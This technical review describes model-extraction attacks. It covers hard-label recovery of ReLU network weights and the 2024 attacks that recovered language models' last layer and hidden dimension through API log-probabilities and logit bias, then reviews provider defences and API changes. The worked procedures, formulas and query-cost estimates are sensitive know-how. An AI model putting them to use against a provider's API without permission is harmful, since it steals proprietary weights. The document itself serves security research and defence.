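The attack can find a unit only if the unit switches on or off somewhere on the decision boundary. Ito, Miura and Todo argued in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that some units in deep networks almost never do.

Units after the first layer receive only zeros and positive numbers, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a second-layer unit computes z₁ + 2z₂ + 0.5, where z₁ and z₂ are outputs of the first layer. The sum is never below 0.5, so the unit is always on and never bends the boundary, and no number of queries will reveal its switching point. Some other units can switch but rarely do. If a unit is off for one input in a billion, an attacker who tries a million inputs will probably never see it switch.

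Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks, with 256 units in each hidden layer, on images of handwritten digits and clothing. They fed the networks random inputs and recorded how often each unit was on. For the unit in each layer that was off least often, the chance of being off shrank exponentially with depth. They also collected a million bends, and the number belonging to each unit was roughly proportional to how often that unit switched. An attacker would therefore need exponentially more queries to find the rarest units as the network gets deeper.

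A unit that is always off doesn't harm the attack because it contributes nothing to the output. One that is always on contributes to every answer, so if the attacker leaves it out, the weights calculated for the next layer are wrong. Ito and colleagues left out one such unit in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. Collecting more bends reduced the error at first, but then the improvement levelled off. The error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the target's width.

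Carlini and colleagues had acknowledged that their attack could miss a unit that doesn't affect the boundary's shape, but thought this unlikely in normally trained networks. Rare units already caused difficulties in their network of four hidden layers, though. The early layers needed a few thousand bends and the later ones up to millions, because some units were almost always off. The two results are compatible, since the attack can be practical on a shallow network and still become exponentially harder with depth. The experiments by Ito and colleagues show that polynomial scaling depends on an assumption that some trained networks don't meet. They are weaker evidence about how quickly the work grows for a skilled attacker, who might use the layers already recovered to steer inputs towards the points where rare units switch.

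### Recovering units that never switch

Ito and colleagues also proposed a way around the problem, which they call cross-layer extraction, using units in the next layer that do switch. A unit that is always on behaves like a plain weighted sum, so its weights carry over into the next layer. If a third-layer unit multiplies the output of the second-layer unit above by 3, it responds to z₁ and z₂ as if it were connected to them directly, with weights of 3 and 6. The third-layer unit's bends can reveal this combined effect, even though the second-layer unit causes none.

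The resulting copy gives the same outputs as the target as long as the units that seemed permanently on or off stay that way. If a rare input switches one of them, the copy can be wrong. Cross-layer extraction therefore does not recover all of the exact weights. It can still satisfy a definition of functional equivalence that allows a small probability of failure, because the inputs where the copy differs are extremely rare.

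### A complete attack using only labels

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, by the same three researchers, points out that finding signs by walking along the boundary is hard through an API, because the attacker has to distinguish real bends from measurement errors and find a new normal whenever a unit from an earlier layer causes a bend. Carlini and colleagues later demonstrated a complete attack using only labels, but on an artificial, untrained network whose structure made the signs easier to find.

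The 2026 paper finds the signs from bends the attacker has already collected. A unit's weights form part of the boundary's normal only when the unit is on, so the normal on that side tends to line up more closely with the weights or their reverse. The cosine of the angle between the normal and the weights measures this alignment. It is 1 or −1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular.

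At the first crease in the earlier example, the cosine between the weights (2, 1, −1) and the normal is 0.87 on the side where the normal is (1, 1, 0) and 0.98 on the side where it is (3, 2, −1). The higher cosine indicates that the unit is on where the normal is (3, 2, −1). With hundreds of inputs, both cosines are usually close to zero, and the difference is visible only over many creases. Trained networks need a further correction because the weights of different units tend to point in similar directions.

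The researchers found 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers of a digit classifier with 128 units per layer, using 50 bends per unit and no additional queries. They then combined this method with cross-layer extraction to attack networks using only labels. These networks were trained on digits and clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The attack recovered every unit except those that were always or almost always off, and the copies matched the targets' labels on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

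This is much stronger evidence than the 2024 tests of separate steps, but the networks had only 64 or 96 hidden units, and 98% agreement is well short of functional equivalence up to numerical error.

The attacker still had to know the number of layers and units. Shen and colleagues removed that requirement, but for an attack on raw numerical outputs. They note that an extended version of the 2024 paper suggests a way to do the same with labels. The attacker would count the groups of bends to find how many units a layer has, and would know that no layers remain once every bend belongs to a known unit. Neither team tested this idea in a complete label-only attack.

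### Filling the gaps by training

An attacker who recovers only some of the weights can try to learn the rest from labels. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues did this in a working draft, *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026). They calculated as many weight directions as they could, estimated the biases and last layer, and then trained the network on the target's labels while keeping the recovered directions fixed.

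For the two smallest artificial networks the researchers tested, the copies agreed with the target on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 inputs. For two CIFAR10 classifiers, agreement was only 56% and 58%, though this was better than training on labels alone. These figures overstate what an attacker with an API could do, because the researchers used the target's gradients, internal activations and true weights to calculate the directions. When they stopped using the true weights to find signs, they got more signs wrong, yet the finished copies still agreed closely with the target, so high agreement is poor evidence that an attack has found the right weights.

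The experiments also covered leaky ReLU, a variant that multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero. On the largest artificial network, the attack recovered 51 to 57 units in the deepest hidden layer with leaky ReLU and none with ordinary ReLU. The advantage didn't appear in every network and layer.

The table compares the four attacks that aim to work from labels.

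| Attack | Largest network | Result | Help beyond labels and a known architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | At most 4 hidden units | Weights, in several hours on one core | None, but works only with a single output |
| Carlini and colleagues | 832 hidden units | Weights, in about 24.5 hours on 256 cores | True normals and perfectly recovered earlier layers |
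| *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* | 96 hidden units | Over 98% agreement on random inputs | None |
| Biswas and colleagues | CIFAR10 classifiers | 56% and 58% agreement | Gradients, internal activations and true weights |

### What still protects the weights

A provider can't rule out extraction of small, fully connected ReLU networks by rounding scores, returning only the highest ones or hiding them all, because it still returns the top label. Rounding to 16 bits mostly stopped the attack in the MIT project, but this doesn't show that the rounded outputs contained too little information to reveal the weights.

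In practice, the money and time needed for queries protect a network, as a rough estimate for the 832-unit classifier shows. It has 3,072 inputs, so measuring one normal takes 3,071 bisections. With two normals per bend and 40 queries per bisection, each bend takes about 250,000 queries. Once the attacker knows the first layer, that falls to about 20,000, because every normal must then be a combination of the weights of 256 known units. A million bends would still take 20 billion queries. At the same rates as before, these would cost $20 million and take more than 60 years if sent one at a time. A better method could reduce these figures considerably, and a network with 16 units per layer would take far fewer queries to attack.

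An attacker who only wants a working classifier can train a copy from labels, which is cheaper. The $8,100 copy that Sanyal and colleagues trained this way classified 84.5% of CIFAR10 images correctly. The network that Carlini and colleagues analysed classified only 52% correctly, which is typical of fully connected ReLU networks on this task. They mention an image model of a different design that reaches 99.5%.

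A provider can also restrict the inputs. The label-only attacks, like the attacks on numerical outputs, need precise arithmetic and finely adjustable inputs. A service that accepts only 8-bit image files limits an attacker to about eight halvings along a single pixel instead of 40, and customers who send photographs would lose nothing.

Deployed models are also much larger than the networks in these experiments. VGG-16, an image network from the time of *Knockoff Nets*, has more than 100 times as many weights as the 832-unit classifier and more than 1,000 times as many as a fully connected digit classifier with 16 units per layer. It also uses convolutional layers, which none of the label-only attacks described here has recovered. Large language models have billions of weights, and an attacker can't bisect between two text prompts.

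## How did log-probabilities and logit bias expose the last layer of language models?

The attacks on small ReLU networks change the input in tiny steps, which isn't possible with text. In early 2024, two groups of researchers instead worked backwards from a language model's outputs by combining two ordinary API features, log-probabilities and logit bias. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues calculated the last layer of two OpenAI models through the public API for less than $20. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and used it to estimate the size of a newer model. OpenAI and Google have since restricted the combined use of these features.

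### Why all answers lie in a small subspace

A language model computes its logits as W · g(p), where W is the last layer's matrix and g(p) is the hidden vector for prompt p. The hidden dimension, h, is much smaller than the vocabulary. In the LLaMA models, h is between 4,096 and 8,192, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. W has only h columns, so every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same h columns. Changing the prompt changes only how much each column contributes.

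Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) notes that the bottleneck limits which probabilities a model can produce and that the two 2024 attacks used it to learn about models behind an API.

Take a model with five tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Four prompts produce these logits:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Fox | Dog | Cat | Horse | Owl |
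|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | (3, 1) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| C | (2, −1) | 4 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| D | (4, 3) | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

An attacker who sees only the logits can still notice that C's logits equal B's minus A's, and that D's equal A's plus B's. The logits for any further prompt would also be a combination of A's and B's. The table has only two independent rows, so the hidden dimension is two.

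Real logits contain small numerical errors, so no row is an exact combination of the others. The attacker uses singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard calculation that splits a table into independent patterns. Each pattern has a singular value, which measures how much it contributes to the table. In the example, the singular values are 14.5, 5.4, 0 and 0. If every logit were wrong by up to 0.005, the last two could rise to about 0.02 at most, still far below 5.4. The attacker sorts the singular values from largest to smallest and finds where they drop by the largest ratio. The number of values before that drop is the hidden dimension.

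Finding the hidden dimension h takes slightly more than h prompts and the logits of only slightly more than h tokens for each prompt, so it requires far fewer queries than recovering W.

### From the subspace to the matrix

The same decomposition also gives W, up to a linear transformation. Let Q be the matrix whose columns are the answers to n prompts, and H the matrix whose columns are the corresponding hidden vectors, so that Q = W · H. SVD rewrites Q as U · Σ · Vᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values and the columns of V are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Multiplying both sides by V gives

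U · Σ = W · (H · V) = W · G

The attacker knows the left-hand side, which includes only the h columns with large singular values. G is an unknown h × h matrix.

In the five-token example, the attacker could simply use the answers to prompts A and B as the two columns of a recovered matrix.

| Token | True row of W | Recovered row |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | (2, 0) | (2, 6) |
| Dog | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |
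| Cat | (1, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| Horse | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Owl | (−1, 1) | (1, −2) |

Each recovered row is the true row multiplied by G, which here has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). This multiplication preserves some relationships between tokens. For example, the rows for dog and cat add up to the row for fox in both columns. It does not preserve lengths or angles. The true rows for fox and horse are perpendicular, but the recovered ones are not. With real data, SVD works better than picking out h answers because it uses all the answers, which reduces the effect of numerical errors.

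More queries can't remove the ambiguity completely. If the rest of the network produced G⁻¹ · g(p) instead of g(p), the recovered matrix would give the same logits. Carlini and colleagues proved that a transformer, the type of network behind these language models, always has other weights, including a different W, that give the same outputs. ReLU networks have a similar ambiguity.

APIs return log-probabilities, which differ from logits by a constant that varies from answer to answer. This constant can add one dimension to the subspace. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) gives the limit on the subspace's dimension as h + 1 for log-probabilities and h for logits. Finlayson and colleagues removed the constant by subtracting the average of all the log-probabilities in an answer from each of them.

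### Tests on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on models with public weights, so they could compare the results with the true values. To measure the error in W, they found the matrix G that best aligned the recovered weights with the real ones. The table gives the remaining root-mean-square (RMS) difference.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Recovered dimension | RMS error in W |
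|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

Randomly initialized weights differed from the real ones by about 0.02, or 33 to 670 times the errors in the table.

The attack found 757 dimensions in GPT-2 Small instead of 768 because the model barely uses some of them. At the researchers' default precision, its hidden vectors varied in only 757 directions. All 768 were visible in 64-bit arithmetic, but the smallest dozen or so singular values were far below the rest. The attack therefore measures how many dimensions a model noticeably uses, which can be fewer than it has.

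Low-precision arithmetic, which defeated the attacks on ReLU networks, did not stop this one. The Pythia and LLaMA models ran in 16-bit arithmetic, and storing LLaMA 7B's weights in 8 or even 4 bits made no meaningful difference to the recovered dimension. Rounding errors are small compared with the large singular values, which come from thousands of answers to unrelated prompts rather than from a tiny change between two nearly identical inputs.

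### Rebuilding the logits five at a time

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a logit bias to as many as 300 tokens. An attacker could therefore choose which tokens appeared in the top five.

The attacker first sends a prompt without any bias and notes the most likely token, R, which serves as a reference. They then send the same prompt with a large bias B on four other tokens. Those four move to the top, and R stays in the top five because it still ranks above all the tokens without a bias. If zᵢ is the original logit of a biased token i and S is the sum of all the exponentials after the bias, the API returns

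yᵢ = zᵢ + B − ln S

y_R = z_R − ln S

The attacker doesn't know S, but it is the same in both lines. Subtracting the second from the first removes it:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

(Carlini and colleagues print this formula with the wrong sign on B, but their definitions lead to the version above.)

In the earlier example of an API that returns only two scores, adding 2 to horse's logit moves it into second place behind fox. The API then returns −0.670 for fox and −1.578 for horse. Subtracting fox's score and the added 2 from horse's score gives −1.578 + 0.670 − 2 = −2.908, which matches the difference between their original logits, 0 for horse and 2.908 for fox.

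With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the other 99,999 tokens take 25,000 queries at four tokens each, plus one query to identify R. Recovering W takes a full set of logits for at least h prompts, or about 51 million queries when the hidden dimension h is 2,048. Finding only the hidden dimension would take about 1.1 million queries, using around 2,100 prompts and 2,100 tokens per prompt.

Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of requests by having the model generate several tokens each time. They gave one token, x, a very large bias and the four tokens of interest a smaller one. The model then wrote x repeatedly, and the API returned the top five log-probabilities at every position. Each position acts as a new prompt, with one more x added to the original text, so a request that generates m tokens reveals 4m logits. OpenAI's API had previously offered an easier method by returning log-probabilities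 for the prompt's own tokens, but the company removed that option in 2023.

Using R as a reference takes up one of the five scores. Both groups found a formula that needs no reference and recovers five logits per query, but it was less accurate in practice. When the bias is large, the five biased probabilities add up to almost exactly 1. The formula depends on the tiny remainder, so small rounding errors have a large effect. Carlini and colleagues had to repeat so many queries that this method needed 0.64 queries per logit instead of the theoretical 0.2, compared with 0.25 for the reference method.

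Finlayson and colleagues also had to account for OpenAI's API sometimes giving slightly different answers to the same request. They suggested that several copies of the model might be running on different hardware. To identify which copy had produced a response, they left two tokens without a bias and used the gap between their log-probabilities. This left only three new tokens per query. They estimated that getting a full set of probabilities would take an average of 133,000 queries if there were four copies.

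### Seeing only the top score

Restricting the API to one log-probability and a bias of either 0 or −1 would prevent the reference method, since the attacker could no longer raise a chosen token's score enough for the API to return it. But Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could still work out the hidden probabilities from changes in the top token's log-probability.

Suppose the API shows only the score for fox, which is 0.6231 in probability terms. Lowering dog's logit by 1 reduces dog's share of the total, so the probability of fox rises to 0.7355. If q is the top probability before the change and q′ is the top probability afterwards, the hidden token's original probability is

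p = (q/q′ − 1) / (1/e − 1)

For dog, this gives (0.8472 − 1) / (−0.6321) = 0.2417, its original score.

This takes one query per logit but is much less precise than the reference method. Most tokens have tiny probabilities, so lowering one of them hardly affects the top score. Rounding the top score could hide these changes.

### Results on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the reference method on five models available on 1 January 2024. The costs below are upper limits.

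| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | RMS error in W | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

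OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were correct. It had already retired the older models, but it asked the researchers not to publish the two dimensions for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers recovered W only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. The often-quoted costs of $200 and $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo apply to the instruct version. Attacking the chat version would have cost four times as much.

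Carlini and colleagues also used the recovered logits to identify which normalization the models used. Language models usually rescale the hidden vector just before the last layer, using either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Only LayerNorm first subtracts the vector's average, which removes one dimension. Models with LayerNorm usually add a constant vector afterwards, which hides this reduction. Carlini and colleagues cancelled the constant by subtracting the average logit vector from every logit vector. The dimension then fell by one for both ada and babbage, as expected with LayerNorm.

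### An estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues applied the method to a later version of the chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, in February 2024. They collected nearly 6,000 full sets of next-token probabilities and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. From this they guessed that the model's hidden dimension was 4,096.

The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 better than it supports 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues chose the lower number because designers traditionally use powers of two, and because faulty answers can only increase the apparent dimension. For example, 504 corrupted answers would make a model with 4,096 dimensions appear to have 4,600. But many models have dimensions that aren't powers of two, including GPT-2 XL with 1,600 and OpenAI's own babbage-002 with 1,536. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*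 (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) lists 4,650 as an upper limit. OpenAI confirmed the other group's unpublished results, but those were for different versions of the model.

Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that the model probably used around 7 billion parameters, because most known models with 4,096 dimensions are about that size. This is an even weaker inference. They pointed out that the total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

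A provider could also falsify the measured hidden dimension without changing the API. Carlini and colleagues added columns to GPT-2 Small's last layer and fed them random noise too small to noticeably affect the model's predictions. The hidden dimension estimated from the singular values was then 1,024 instead of the true 768.

### Bisecting on the bias

An attacker who gets no log-probabilities can still recover the logits if the API accepts a logit bias. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the token with the highest logit. The smallest bias that makes the model choose another token equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest one.

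To find the gap between fox and horse, the attacker could start with a bias of 4 on horse, and the model would answer "horse". A bias of 2 gives "fox", 3 gives "horse", and 2.5, 2.75 and 2.875 all give "fox". A seventh query at 2.9375 gives "horse", so the gap lies between 2.875 and 2.9375. Each further query halves that range. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had already described this search as a way to obtain probabilities for recovering hidden prompts. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, 2025) further developed this use of the same access.

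If the gap can be up to 100 and the attacker wants to find it to within a millionth, each token takes 27 queries. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 2.7 million queries per prompt. Finlayson and colleagues gave 800,000, apparently because they used a base-10 logarithm instead of base 2, which is needed because each query halves the range. Correcting this would raise their estimated cost of attacking a model like gpt-3.5-turbo from $16,384 to about $54,000.

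Carlini and colleagues made the search cheaper by biasing many tokens at once. Suppose the attacker adds biases to 300 tokens and the model chooses token k. The attacker then knows that

z_k + b_k ≥ z_j + b_j

for every other token j, where b is each token's bias. One answer can therefore narrow the possible range of many logits. The method works best when the attacker sets the biases so that all the tokens have a similar chance of winning. An answer that could be any of about 300 tokens carries up to roughly eight bits of information, while an answer that could be one of two carries at most one.

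The table compares the methods. Precision is the average number of bits to which the recovered logits matched the true ones.

| Method | API returns | Precision (bits) | Queries per logit | Queries for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | Top 5 log-probabilities | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| Formula without a reference | Top 5 log-probabilities | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
| Bias of −1 | Top log-probability | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
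| Bisection, one token at a time | Chosen token | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1 million |
| Many tokens at once | Chosen token | 15.7 | 5.4 | 540,000 |
| Many tokens, balanced biases | Chosen token | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

The best method without log-probabilities needed about 15 times as many queries as the reference method and was somewhat less precise. Carlini and colleagues calculated that no method could do much better if the logits were independent and spread evenly over the allowed range. At 18 bits of precision, the minimum would be about three queries per logit. A better attack might need fewer, because real logits lie in a small subspace and so are not independent.

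Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that, because of the subspace, an attacker who has collected about h full answers needs the logits of only about h tokens to work out the rest of any new answer. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, this reduces the number of queries for each later answer by a factor of about 24. Anyone could publish the initial set for others to use, so the large number of queries needed to collect it is not lasting protection. The shortcut can't reduce the number of queries needed to recover W.

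Top-k truncation offered little protection in these APIs because users could choose which tokens entered the top k. Removing log-probabilities would have made the attack about ten times as expensive, according to Carlini and colleagues. At that rate, extracting babbage's matrix would still have cost only about $120. Removing logit bias would have stopped every method in the table. In a post about the paper, they said that providers without this setting, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable. They warned in the paper that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might also leak logits.

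### What the attackers did not get

The last layer, W, is only a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, W has 8,192 × 32,000 entries, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model's parameters. In LLaMA 7B, the share is about 2%. An attacker with W can't compute the model's answer to a new prompt without g, the rest of the network. Neither group obtained a working copy of a model.

The attack recovered the last layer's weight matrix, W, only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix, G. For babbage, G has 2,048 × 2,048 entries, or about 4.2 million unknowns. In principle, an attacker can eliminate about half of these unknowns. The final normalization puts the hidden vectors on a sphere, and W stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid (a higher-dimensional ellipse). Fitting the ellipsoid to the model's answers would determine W up to a rotation or reflection. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated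 this on a model with 14 million parameters.

The fit takes far more money and computation for larger models. Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that collecting the answers would cost $1,056 for babbage-002 and about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, if its hidden dimension is 4,650. The computation grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension. They extrapolated from fits with at most 256 dimensions to estimate that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors, but cautioned that this was only a rough guide. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) still describes the best known method as needing a number of queries proportional to the cube of the hidden dimension.

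Rounded weights might help an attacker resolve the ambiguity. If a provider stores W with only 4 or 8 bits per weight, most choices of G would produce weights that aren't among the allowed values. Finding the right G is NP-hard in general, so there may be no efficient method, although particular cases could be easier.

Extending the attack to the next layer down is even harder, because the method relies on the last layer being linear and the earlier layers are nonlinear. Carlini and colleagues answered "Probably not" when they considered whether an extension could steal the entire model.

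Later work has recovered inner layers only when the attacker has much more access. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked the feed-forward blocks inside small image transformers, assuming that the attacker could send any vector directly into a block and read its raw output. From 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of the block's first-layer weights with an average cosine similarity above 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. Rounding the outputs or adding noise weakened the attack until the researchers adjusted their step size, much as wider steps had helped against rounding in ReLU networks. Users of an ordinary language-model API can neither choose a block's input nor see its output. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover the weights of attention layers from outputs, but in a simplified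 setting without immediate practical implications.

The two groups drew different conclusions about what providers should do. Finlayson and colleagues argued that the benefits to customers outweighed the harm and that providers didn't need to change their APIs. Each model has a different subspace, so a customer can use it to check which model produced an answer. If the model's answers change but the subspace stays the same, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. They doubted that knowing the hidden dimension would help a competitor build a better product. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, but they were more concerned about what later attacks might add, and proposed several defences. They left open whether such attacks threaten providers more than distillation, which can give an attacker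 a useful model without revealing any of the original's weights.

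## How have providers restricted log-probabilities and logit bias since 2024?

Before publishing their attack, Carlini and colleagues described it to every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI later went further with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which returns no log-probabilities. Many hosts of open models still returned them in 2025.

### Defences against the last-layer attack

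The attack works because users can obtain the logits of tokens they choose and those logits lie in a small subspace. Most of the defences Carlini and colleagues proposed restrict the API, and two change the model. The table also includes rounding, which they didn't propose, and the fix that OpenAI adopted.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops every published version | Users can't steer the choice of tokens |
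| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Stops it if the list is short | Users can ban tokens but not favour them |
| Refuse requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities | Makes it 10 to 15 times as expensive | Users can't see scores for a steered answer |
| Report log-probabilities from before the bias (OpenAI) | Makes it 10 to 15 times as expensive | Users can't choose which tokens get a score |
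| Add noise to the logits | Stops it if there is enough noise | Less accurate answers |
| Round the log-probabilities | Raises the price at most | Less precise scores |
| Limit logit-bias requests per prompt | Stops it if the limit holds | The provider must track everyone's prompts |
| Make the last layer nonlinear | Stops it | A much larger last layer |
| Add fake dimensions to the last layer | Hides the hidden dimension | Slight noise in the answers |

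Carlini and colleagues say that a list of banned tokens would prevent their attack, but this is true only if the list is short or does not affect the reported scores. If a user can ban any number of tokens and the API returns the five highest log-probabilities among the rest, the user can ban the top four and see the fifth again with four new ones. The repeated token lets the user put all the scores on the same scale, and the user can continue this way through the whole vocabulary. With at most 300 banned tokens, the user would see scores for only the 300 or so most likely tokens, too few to find a hidden dimension in the thousands.

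Two of the defences hide how a logit bias changes the scores but still let users change the answer with it. An attacker can then use methods that read only the chosen token. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough full outputs from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $512 with log-probabilities. At the same price per request, the best method without them would cost about $7,600, which a competitor could easily afford.

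Carlini and colleagues added noise to logits from ada, babbage and GPT-2, then recalculated the last layer. They used the same noise whenever a prompt was repeated, so an attacker could not average it out by asking again. More noise made extraction harder, but they measured only the error in the recovered matrix, not the harm to the model's answers. Adding noise to the reported scores alone would not affect an attacker who reads only the chosen token. To hinder that attacker, the provider has to add noise to the logits that determine the choice, which also changes the text customers receive.

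Rounding works much like noise that stays the same for each prompt. Rounding to two decimals changes each log-probability by at most 0.005, and errors of that size left the hidden dimension obvious in the earlier five-token example. But in a larger table, with 3,000 prompts and 50,000 tokens, random errors of this size would produce singular values up to about 0.8, which could hide the model's weakest dimensions. Rounding doesn't affect an attacker who reads only the chosen token.

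A provider could limit logit-bias requests so that an attacker learns fewer logits per prompt than the model has dimensions. At five logits per request, a limit of 819 requests would protect a model with 4,096 dimensions. The provider could not base the limit on the model's true size, because the limit would then reveal that size. The provider would also have to count requests across all customers, since an attacker can open several accounts. Carlini and colleagues warn that keeping such a record creates privacy risks. They also consider detecting suspicious queries, but note that attackers can often evade existing detectors.

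The most thorough defence is to split the last layer in two and put a nonlinear function in between, so that the logits no longer lie in a small subspace. The second part then needs more inputs than there are tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would have more than 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million in an ordinary last layer with 4,096 dimensions. Adding fake dimensions takes far fewer resources, and it made GPT-2 Small look wider than it is. But the subspace that an attacker recovers would still contain the real one, and if the noise changes with every request, repeating a prompt might expose the fake part.

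Finlayson and colleagues found no obvious fix that kept both the usual architecture and a comparably useful API. Removing logit bias is simple and effective, so their objection is that customers would lose the feature.

### What OpenAI and Google changed in 2024

OpenAI added log-probabilities to its Chat Completions API on 15 December 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Developers later noticed that their code had stopped working because logit bias no longer changed the log-probabilities that the API returned, although it still influenced which token the model chose. A user on OpenAI's forum dated the change to 3 March 2024 in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now*.

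In the earlier example, a bias of 2 brought "horse" into the top two, so the API returned its score. With the same bias under the new rules, the model still answers "horse" about a fifth of the time, but the API returns the top two scores without the bias, which are 0.6231 for "fox" and 0.2417 for "dog".

For this fix to work, the API must also withhold the chosen token's log-probability when that token is outside the reported list. Otherwise, a user could force any token into the answer with a large bias and read its original log-probability, which would reveal one logit per request.

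A user in a second thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated the change to about 4 March and noticed that the API now returned up to 20 log-probabilities instead of five. The longer list would have let the original attack recover 19 logits per request instead of four, but users could no longer choose which tokens appeared in it.

OpenAI's changelog has no entry for the change, so its date comes from these reports. Carlini and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI, confirm what the company changed and say it did so in response to their attack. Another user in the second thread guessed, without offering evidence, that OpenAI no longer wanted to reveal the size of its models because the newer ones were smaller.

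Google's PaLM-2 API was also vulnerable, but less is known about what Google changed or when. Carlini and colleagues say only that both companies' measures prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

### What providers offer now

GPT-6 Astra supports neither log-probabilities nor custom values for temperature and top_p, a setting that limits sampling to the most likely tokens. Users have reported getting log-probabilities from some GPT-5 models with reasoning off, but OpenAI removed that option for GPT-6 Astra. The changelog gives no reason for these restrictions, so it is not evidence that OpenAI meant to prevent extraction. A fixed temperature still makes bisection harder, because the method relies on a temperature of 0 to get the same answer every time. The changelog entries for the other GPT-6 models don't mention log-probabilities.

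OpenAI is also retiring many of the models that returned log-probabilities. *Shared*, a page in OpenAI's API reference, lists shutdown dates of 23 October 2026 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. An undated OpenAI help page explains how to use logit bias.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on other providers. It surveyed OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. OpenRouter listed 813 endpoints, each of which is one model from one provider. The researchers sent every endpoint the prompt "x" and asked for a single token. They got a valid answer from 710, and many of the failures were due to rate limits. When they repeated the request and asked for log-probabilities, 164 of the 710 endpoints (23%) returned them.

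That percentage doesn't show how much of the market returns log-probabilities. A popular open model counts once for every company that hosts it, and an endpoint with a handful of users counts as much as one with millions. The survey also didn't test logit bias.

The table combines the survey with the other evidence. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and the companies in the last two rows host models that others developed.

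| Provider | Log-probabilities | Most tokens shown | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not from GPT-6 Astra; available from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 20 | Yes, without effect on the reported scores |
| Google | Available from Gemini 2.0 | At least 20 | Vulnerable in early 2024, then changed |
| Anthropic | Not among the providers that Chauvin and colleagues tracked | – | Not offered in 2024 |
| xAI | From all its models on OpenRouter in 2025 | 8 | Not surveyed |
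| DeepSeek | From DeepSeek V3.1 in 2025 | 20 | Not surveyed |
| Azure, Fireworks | From some models in 2025 | 5 | Not surveyed |
| Chutes, Crusoe, Hyperbolic, Lambda, Nebius | From some models in 2025 | 20 | Not surveyed |

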